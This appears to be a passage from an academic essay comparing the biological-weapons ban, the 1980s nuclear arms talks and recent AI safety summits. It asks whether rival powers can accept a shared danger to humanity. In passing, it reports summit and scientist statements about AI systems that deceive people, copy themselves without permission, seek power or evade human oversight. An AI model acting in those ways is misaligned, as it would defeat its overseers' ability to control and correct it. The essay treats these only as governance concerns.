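National Security Council staff had set out the case against biological weapons in October 1969. A small quantity of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict its effects or confine them to the target. Retaliation in kind would come too late to achieve anything. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, later estimated that the disease would take perhaps two weeks to appear and that striking back would take another two. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological weapons redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", and every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep only defensive research.

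Even the Joint Chiefs made little effort to keep biological weapons. At the November meeting their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, defended the stockpile as a cheap deterrent, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. But he conceded that the military felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

Not everyone shared this low opinion of the weapons. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer, objects that the military had tested delivery systems and shown they could cover large areas. Secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the American program. The review suggests that planners feared poor countries would acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon's renunciation was partly meant to mislead those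 countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having. On this reading, biological weapons could be very valuable to a country without nuclear weapons, even though they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The October summary does call the agents inexpensive and within reach of virtually any industrial nation. But nobody at the November meeting mentioned proliferation as a reason, so this motive remains an inference.

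Moral revulsion affected the decision mainly by making biological weapons politically damaging to keep. The staff judged the political consequences of keeping a full capability "unacceptable". On the eve of the meeting Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that nobody could support biological warfare, though people could support biological research. Laird also wanted to protect the chemical arsenal. He complained that people who opposed one kind of weapon went on to oppose the other, and he wanted the government to stop discussing them together. Criticism of the use of herbicides in Vietnam made the problem worse. By giving up biological weapons, the administration could hope to answer some of its critics and keep its chemical weapons, which it valued more.

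At one meeting, the same men, under the same public pressure, decided whether to keep two widely hated kinds of weapon, and they kept only the kind the generals wanted. The scientists' petition had specifically criticized the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, but Nixon kept the right to use both. The comparison between the two kinds of weapon is probably the best evidence in the case that low expected military value makes a ban possible and that revulsion alone does not.

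### What the claim about humanity contributed

In public, Nixon spoke of the danger to humanity. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", that they might cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". None of this language appears in the secret directive that put his decision into effect. The closest remark in the minutes of the November meeting is DuBridge's, that scientists were unsure about possible epidemics. Nixon talked more about presentation, and wanted a positive statement that would be an example of leadership while keeping national security in mind. Neither he nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, as the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, notes with some surprise.

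The danger to humanity had some influence on the decision, but self-interest seems to have mattered most in Washington. A germ that spreads beyond its target threatens everyone, and it is also a poor weapon because it may reach the attacker's own troops and population. Johnson's advisers had made both points in the same memo. The scientists who warned of epidemics were therefore also giving the Pentagon a practical reason to lose interest in biological weapons, and their campaign made the weapons politically harder to keep. If the generals had believed that they needed germs to deter Moscow, the warnings of epidemics probably would not have prevailed.

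Lewis-Jones's view is that states act for humanity when doing so is part of their own national security. That fits this record better than the claim that the humanity and national security narratives exclude each other, because Nixon's officials never had to put humanity ahead of the nation.

Soviet motives are much less clear, and they complicate the argument from military value. At about the time Nixon ended the American program, the Soviet government decided to build a large one of its own, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). Scientists were learning to move genes between organisms, and Soviet planners hoped to create strains more useful in war than anything found in nature. So Moscow's reason for signing the ban cannot have been that it thought biological weapons were worthless. It could sign and still build them because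 nobody would be able to check.

### A treaty without inspectors

The convention has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had tried to remove in 1946. Kissinger's options paper for the November meeting had already noted that the British draft provided for no on-site inspections, and at the meeting he grouped the Geneva Protocol with other "unverifiable" agreements.

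They could accept this because they saw little value in the weapons. The United States had already decided to give up its own and intended to answer any Soviet germ attack with other weapons. In his announcement, Nixon promised that American intelligence would keep watching what other countries did and that the United States would not be vulnerable to surprise. The weapons' low expected value made the ban easier to reach, but it also made its drafters less careful about enforcement.

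The Soviet program continued for nearly two decades after the treaty, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. It included five military facilities and almost 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organization. The cover was plausible because making a vaccine takes largely the same equipment and skills as making a biological weapon.

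In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Telegrams in Mauroni's collection show that American diplomats pressed Moscow about the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The full size of the program became known only after senior scientists defected to the West in 1989 and 1992.

In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely suggested to Moscow that the Americans had a hidden biological weapons program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended. With no inspectors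 on either side, Nixon had no easy way to prove that he had kept his word.

After the Cold War, governments spent years negotiating a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Dando and Whitby (2025) describe this as the traditional approach to arms control, with declarations by each state, routine visits and inspections on demand, much as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the protocol "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance", would do little to deter cheating, and would expose national security secrets and confidential business information. The first objection has some merit, because a small laboratory is easy to hide and legitimate work looks much like weapons work. The concern about business information would have had little force in 1972, when the biotechnology industry barely existed.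 Rissanen (2002) reports in *Left in Limbo* that a review conference of the treaty's members opened in November 2001 with accusations of cheating and ended on December 7 in a suspension that nobody had expected.

On December 7, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of the convention's members that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance and that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world might never recover, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Analysts are uncertain how much of the Soviet capability Russia has dismantled, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

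### How much acceptance there was, and the lesson for AI

Both powers acknowledged the danger to humanity, though not very strongly. Nixon spoke of global epidemics and mankind's destruction, and the parties to the treaty, including the Soviet Union, declare in its preamble that they are acting "for the sake of all mankind". Both also made a real commitment by renouncing an entire class of weapons, not merely its use. The United States did so mostly because the weapons had little value, and only partly because of the danger to humanity. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, while the Soviet Union violated the treaty on a large scale until the Soviet state collapsed.

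The ban on biological weapons is only limited evidence that rivals could agree to restrict AI. Agreement was easiest for powers that expected little advantage from the weapons they gave up, or that, like the Soviet Union, could sign without giving them up. Washington and Beijing now expect large economic and military advantages from AI, whereas Nixon's officials expected little from biological weapons. They also have no older weapon that could replace AI, as nuclear weapons could replace biological ones in 1969. Because the expected advantages are so large, signing an unverified AI treaty would be even weaker evidence of restraint than the Soviet signature was in 1972.

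The precedent fits better if a ban covers only AI systems that nobody can reliably control. Such a system could harm the country that released it, the same defect that put the Pentagon off biological weapons. But a government may decide that new technology can fix such a defect. Soviet planners hoped that genetic engineering would turn the unreliable germs the Americans had given up on into better weapons. A government that believed its engineers were close to making a dangerous AI system controllable would have a similar reason to keep working on it in secret.

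## Nuclear war as a shared danger, 1983–1987

When Nixon gave up germ weapons, he could still rely on nuclear weapons. Persuading the United States or the Soviet Union to give up nuclear weapons was bound to be harder, because both had built their defense around them. Yet in 1985 their leaders jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Only a few years earlier, relations had been about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. So intense rivalry does not always stop governments from accepting a danger to humanity.

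### The autumn of 1983

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people after it strayed into Soviet airspace. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Western Europe, and the commander of the Soviet missile defense forces compared them to a cocked pistol held to Moscow's temple. From November 7 to 11, NATO staffs rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to many histories, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first.

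In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Simon Miles traces most of this story to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. In East German and Czechoslovak archives, Miles found intelligence reports that treated the exercise as routine. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, spent its next meeting on domestic business. Soviet forces also ended their alert on November 9, as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which suggests that they did not expect a real strike.

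The National Security Archive (2025) has published documents that support the more alarming version. Leonard Perroots, an American general, reported that a Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Miles makes a strong case that the Politburo did not expect an attack, though the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Perroots worried that American forces might have answered the Soviet alert with one of their own, which could have gone wrong even without panic in the Politburo.

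President Ronald Reagan came to think Soviet leaders were afraid, whether or not they were. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for November 18, he described them as "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them no one intended to do it. But in a 1988 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either irrational or faking, and that he should ignore them in both cases. The diary entry is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time, but it does not mention Able Archer.

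The same entry records a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. It also discusses *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet weapons destroy Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it, according to the notes published with Reagan's diary for November 20. Reagan had watched a tape in October, and he wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day that it left him "greatly depressed". But it did not change his mind about the remedy. He concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. By November he was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda, and his officials would present it as an argument for existing policy.

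### Nuclear winter

That December, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear winter* in *Science*. They argued that the smoke from burning cities could do more harm than the explosions. Their first model used a war scenario, including the number and size of the warheads, to estimate how much smoke and dust would rise. The second tracked how the particles grew, spread and fell out of the air. The third calculated how much sunlight would get through and how far temperatures would drop.

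In the main scenario of "Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983), 5,000 megatons of explosions lowered land temperatures to about −20°C within about a month and kept them below normal for most of a year. The smoke would circle the Earth within two weeks, so countries far from the fighting would suffer too. Even 100 megatons might bring months of freezing weather if they fell on large cities. A successful first strike could therefore ruin the country that launched it, much as a germ weapon could infect the army that used it.

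Critics pointed out that the climate model was one-dimensional. It represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so winds could not carry warmth from the oceans to the land, and it treated the rain that washes out smoke crudely. In their 1990 reassessment, *Climate and Smoke*, the scientists who built the model described the early figures as first-order estimates. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews the research since then. Many later studies found less drastic effects, though most still found serious ones. Improved models in the early 1990s gave average cooling over land of 10 to 20 degrees. In 2007 researchers estimated that even a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by 1.25 degrees, but in 2018 a Los Alamos team found almost no effect.

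Scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would affect the climate (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) attributes the disagreement to uncertainty that builds up at each step, from the choice of targets to the fires, the soot and the climate.

The debate over nuclear winter was political from the start. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, thinks political interests influenced both the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them. Sagan (1983) presented the findings to policymakers in *Foreign Affairs* and called for cutting the world's arsenals to a level too low to cause a nuclear winter, which he put at somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. According to Scouras and colleagues, the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of nuclear winter only strengthened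 the case for preventing war, and warned against relaxing deterrence. Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield. Soviet officials cited it as a reason for Washington to accept their arms control proposals, though a witness told Congress in 1984 that he saw no sign that it had affected Soviet strategy or civil defense.

Sagan also suggested that American and Soviet scientists study nuclear winter together. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, refused because he thought Soviet scientists tainted their findings with politics, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. Both governments took up the claim that nuclear war threatened everyone, and each found that it supported what it already wanted to do. Governments could treat warnings about losing control of AI the same way.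 As with nuclear winter, nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question, and a government can agree that uncontrolled AI would be a disaster and conclude that it must build the safest version first.

### What reached Reagan and Gorbachev

In February 1985, Reagan said that "a great many reputable scientists" expected a nuclear war to "wipe out the Earth as we know it" (quoted by Retro Report). In an interview the same day, he said there was no question that the United States was militarily behind the Soviet Union (Reagan Library, 1985). He seems to have combined the narrative of a threat to humanity with that of a threat to the nation without much discomfort, although Deogin argues that a government cannot hold both together.

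Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader the following month. He later told Salon (2000) that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". In an interview with Der Spiegel (2015), he said his government had understood that nuclear confrontation threatened all of humanity, and he mentioned the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986 when discussing the consequences. He was recalling these events fifteen and nearly thirty years later, and he had a reputation to protect. The leaders knew of the nuclear winter claim and repeated it, but Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it significantly affected either country's arms reductions.

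The influence of personal contacts is easier to trace. In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Evgeny Chazov, who was also a doctor to the Soviet leadership, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The organization won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, knew Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev on science. In his memoir, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), von Hippel recalls visiting Velikhov in Moscow in April 1986, while the Soviet Union was observing a moratorium on nuclear tests. When Velikhov asked if he had any ideas, von Hippel said he knew people who wanted to monitor the Soviet test site, and Velikhov proposed inviting them to Moscow. That summer American seismologists set up instruments near the site, in Kazakhstan. Gromyko had told the UN in 1946 that the inspection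 Baruch wanted was incompatible with sovereignty. Forty years later a few scientists had helped to make foreign monitoring acceptable to the Soviet government, at least in one place.

### From Geneva to the INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Leaders on both sides had voiced this concern before the scares of 1983, but the joint statement was new. Reagan had used the same words in public in April 1982, according to Wittner in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, while his administration was trying to calm Western protests against its nuclear policies. Miles quotes Yuri Andropov, one of Gorbachev's predecessors, telling an American visitor in June 1983 that war might come "through miscalculation" and that this danger was their common foe.

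Reagan and Gorbachev came closest to acting on the shared danger of nuclear war at Reykjavik in October 1986, where they discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted research on Reagan's proposed missile shield confined to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Reagan saw the shield as insurance against cheating, while Gorbachev saw it as a way for the United States to gain an advantage or start a new arms race in space. As in 1946, each side objected to the other's idea of how to disarm safely.

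Gorbachev then agreed to deal with missiles in Europe separately, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty provided for inspections. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, visited its bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch at the gates of one of its missile plants.

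### Why Moscow agreed

Gorbachev himself told Der Spiegel that the economic burden of the arms race "did indeed play a role". Notes written by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev before the Reykjavik summit are stronger evidence, because they record what Gorbachev said in private. He told the officials preparing for the summit that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

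Reagan credited American pressure for the change in Soviet policy. He said in Time's *The Alternative Is So Terrible* that Moscow had seen a determined defense policy, and that "the crowning thing" was research on missile defense. The INF Treaty partly supports this. Moscow refused when Reagan proposed scrapping intermediate-range missiles in 1981, but once American missiles were in Europe, Soviet negotiators could get them removed by giving up their own. However, the Soviets had first responded to the missiles' arrival by walking out of the talks. The political scientist Janice Stein, questioning Gorbachev in Peace Magazine's *Our common home*, called it a mistake to think the American build-up had forced the change.

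Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced much the same economy and American pressure, but neither made such concessions. This suggests that Gorbachev himself explains at least the timing. The economy and the American missiles probably explain why his colleagues went along. He also had an unusual partner in Reagan, who disliked nuclear weapons and looked forward to eliminating them all in the same March 1983 speech that called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Sears lists political leaders' beliefs among his three conditions, and here they seem to have mattered a great deal. That makes the theory less useful for prediction, since few people in 1983 could have known who would soon be running the Soviet Union.

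### Why deterrence survived

The INF Treaty removed only a few percent of the two arsenals. Tens of thousands of warheads remained, many times Sagan's limit, so if he was right, nuclear winter was just as possible as before.

Lewis-Jones argues that states stop short like this because of their need for "ontological security", a stable sense of what they are. The leaders at Geneva knew that nuclear war threatened everyone, he says, yet they continued to rely on deterrence, which could fail and destroy their own countries. He concludes that survival cannot be what guides them. In his account, a nuclear-armed state sees itself as a nuclear power and defines itself against an enemy. The routine of deterrence confirms this identity even while it endangers the population, so disarmament feels like a threat. One of his examples is NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long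 as nuclear weapons exist. As a remedy, he proposes "common security", in which rivals seek safety with each other and keep their standing as great powers without the weapons.

The inference from the Geneva sentence is hasty, because a leader can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and also that deterrence is the best way to prevent one, as Reagan's diary shows he did. The belief in deterrence may be wrong, but it is still a belief about survival. Reykjavik also fits Lewis-Jones's argument poorly, because two leaders of nuclear powers were ready to discuss giving up the weapons and fell out over protection against cheating. His argument fits the institutions around them better. Many allied governments and American officials were appalled that Reagan had even discussed abolition, and the habits of an alliance may partly explain their reaction.

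### What the case does to the argument from rivalry

Both governments acknowledged in words that nuclear war threatened humanity. The Geneva sentence doesn't mention humanity, but Reagan spoke of wiping out the Earth, and Scouras and colleagues report that the official Soviet position was that nuclear winter would be disastrous for all humankind. The INF Treaty was also a real commitment, with intrusive inspections, though it covered only a small part of the danger. Both sides destroyed the missiles it banned, and the ban outlasted the Soviet Union. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, an accusation Russia denied.

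There is too little evidence that the nuclear winter claim changed policy to count it among the successes or near-successes, as Sears did. The broader idea that nuclear war endangered everyone was more successful, since both leaders accepted it and wanted to act on it. But they acted only where each also saw a gain for his own country. The Soviet Union secured the removal of American missiles that could reach it within minutes, and the United States secured the removal of a larger number of Soviet missiles.

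Intense rivalry did not prevent the two powers from recognizing nuclear war as a common danger. Both had acknowledged it in some form by 1983, when they were barely on speaking terms. The rivalry was fading by 1987, which partly explains the treaty but explains much less about the earlier acknowledgement. It also faded partly because of these talks, so its decline can't be treated as a condition that had to come first. Rivalry did limit what the two powers would give up. Even two leaders who both wanted abolition could not agree on how to protect themselves while they disarmed.

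## The 2023 extinction statement and the AI safety summits

The best-known warning about AI is one sentence long, whereas the atomic scientists of 1945 and the climate modelers of 1983 set out their warnings in detailed papers. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization in San Francisco, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

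More than 300 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* when it came out, according to Fortune (2023). The list begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic come next, but Meta's leaders did not sign. Further down, the list includes researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the chief of research of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, a former UN disarmament chief, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter.

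In the terms of securitization theory, the signatories were the securitizing actors and humanity was the referent object. But a full securitizing move also includes a call for exceptional measures, and the statement contained none. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, had called for an immediate six-month pause in training AI systems (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The Center for AI Safety mainly wanted to "open up discussion" and show how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Leaving out measures helped with that, because a company head and a disarmament official could both sign without agreeing on whether the company should train its next model.

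The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went a little further. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "global action" and said the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He also wanted people to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. Bohr had such conversations with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but achieved little.

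The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made the threat from AI somewhat more familiar, since both have killed people on a scale that everyone can picture. But it left the remedy open, because a "global priority" could mean acting as governments did when they confined whole populations to their homes within weeks of a pandemic, or living with the danger, as they have with nuclear weapons for eighty years.

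Within four months, on September 13, 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the full sentence to the European Parliament. She attributed it to AI developers and experts, so she was passing on their claim more than making it herself. She then proposed passing the EU's AI Act quickly and creating a global scientific panel like the IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments (von der Leyen, 2023). She also announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's supercomputers. Earlier in the speech, she had called keeping a European edge in critical technologies "an economic and national security imperative". Offering more computing power for AI is an odd response to a warning of extinction, even though start-ups were not the developers the experts worried about most.

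### What governments signed at Bletchley

On November 1 and 2, 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China took part, but Russia did not. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI models had the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The possible causes they listed included "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning loss of control over AI.

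This was a considerable step for two rivals. Yet the declaration never mentions extinction or the survival of humanity. It singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and a government could sign it while thinking only of a very bad cyberattack or an engineered epidemic. On the scale of acceptance, it falls just short of acknowledgement in words.

The governments promised much less than they acknowledged. They resolved to study the risks together, support a network of researchers, meet again and develop "respective risk-based policies", which each country would write for itself. They did not agree to limit what anyone could build or to allow inspections. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" qualify several promises, including the pledge to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

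On the second day, a smaller group of ten states, the European Union and ten companies went somewhat further and agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release, according to *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). The governments would share results where they safely could. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests. China was not part of this group, so the summit's most practical outcome covered only one of the two powers that matter most, the United States.

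### From Seoul to New Delhi

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States, described loss of control more precisely. According to "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognized that severe risks could come from systems able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Bletchley's vaguer wording may have been easier for Beijing to sign, but that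 is a guess.

The leaders in Seoul were less direct than their ministers. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and did not mention catastrophe. On paper, sixteen companies, some of them Chinese, promised more than the states did. According to the UK government, they promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider the risks unmanageable.

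By the Paris summit of February 2025, the thresholds had disappeared from the joint text. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) covers access to AI, jobs, energy and market concentration, and mentions the earlier voluntary commitments. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. In *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, Nover (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity. His speech is better evidence of the American position than the missing signature, because the text contained no warning of catastrophe for the United States to reject. Some people in Paris were still worried, including Pierre Vandier, a French admiral and NATO commander, who warned that unless people eventually learned to control AI, they would "lose control of everything"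 (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*).

More than eighty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The text in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk". Critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

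Washington and Beijing have thus both endorsed two of the summit declarations. The first warned of catastrophe, and the second contained little that any government would want to refuse. By then, France and India wanted to talk about investment and access, and a new American administration disliked regulation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov would probably see this as eternalizing, since an urgent danger had become the subject of a regular series of conferences.

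### Scientists add the measures

While the summit texts grew milder, scientists began to ask for the measures that the 2023 statement had left out. Some made their requests through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

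In Beijing the following March, the participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports. They proposed red lines against systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice in September 2024, they issued a statement on enforcement, excerpted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. It proposed that developers be required to show their own governments that a system will not cross the red lines, and that countries could deny market access to anyone who ignored global standards. They also called for research on verification, the problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan and that the Biological Weapons Convention left unsolved.

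These meetings resemble the contacts between von Hippel and Velikhov in the 1980s, except that Velikhov advised Gorbachev directly. Chinese officials attended the Beijing dialogue. Today in the Markets called this a sign of tacit official endorsement, but attending a meeting doesn't commit a government to anything.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that made a complete securitizing move. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists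 among them Hinton and Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its list does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed the 2023 statement and whose companies would have to obey the ban.

Russell signed, but he said that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures. He was making an exceptional measure sound like ordinary regulation, which may be politically wise. The institute also released a poll of Americans in which 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow,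 because some of the 95 percent may want a regulated race or have no opinion.

Von der Leyen's idea of a scientific panel has fared better than any ban. The countries at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out on February 3, 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The experts had full discretion over the content, which protects the report from political pressure but also means that governments have not accepted its findings. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The report was supposed to inform the New Delhi summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), but the summit's declaration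 did not mention risk.

### How far the experts disagree

A government that prefers to wait can point to disagreement among experts. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey is three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

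Some prominent people give higher figures. Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, a figure raised at a public discussion with two Chinese experts that Pekingnology transcribed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. All of these numbers are personal judgments, whereas the nuclear winter researchers could calculate smoke, sunlight and temperature in turn and argue about each step.

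Bareis and colleagues question whether the scenarios are plausible. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Several papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or aware of their own mortality. The criticism is fair to those papers, but it doesn't apply to the more common worry described earlier, which requires only a capable system with the wrong goals. The review also covers only papers indexed in two academic databases as of September 2024, and much of the technical work on AI safety appears elsewhere. Bareis and colleagues also object that such warnings draw attention away from present harms, but that doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

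A 5 percent chance of extinction would justify a good deal of caution by a government. Giving up a technology because of a number no one can check is harder to justify, especially if a rival may not give it up. Expert disagreement is therefore probably less of an obstacle to states acknowledging the threat than to their making commitments to address it.

### Companies that warn and race

The company heads who signed the 2023 statement went on to build much more capable systems. Critics suspected that the statement was marketing, since warning that a product could cause human extinction also implies that it is powerful. Bareis and colleagues argue that alarmist claims about AI bring attention, political power and venture capital to the people who make them. Sam Altman of OpenAI strengthened the suspicion at the Paris summit by saying that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according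 to the Los Angeles Times.

Marketing doesn't fully explain the warning, because many of the academics who signed it had no AI model to sell. The companies also have an argument for building AI while warning about it. Anthropic, for example, has long held that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. The argument may be sincere, but any competitor can use it too. It also follows the same logic as national securitization, in which the remedy for a danger is to get ahead of a rival.

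Warnings are more convincing when people give something up to make them. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Neither man had a company's product to promote by leaving, though resigning is better evidence that they were sincere than that they were right.

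On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 extinction statement Anthropic's leaders had signed, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not share one view of the danger.

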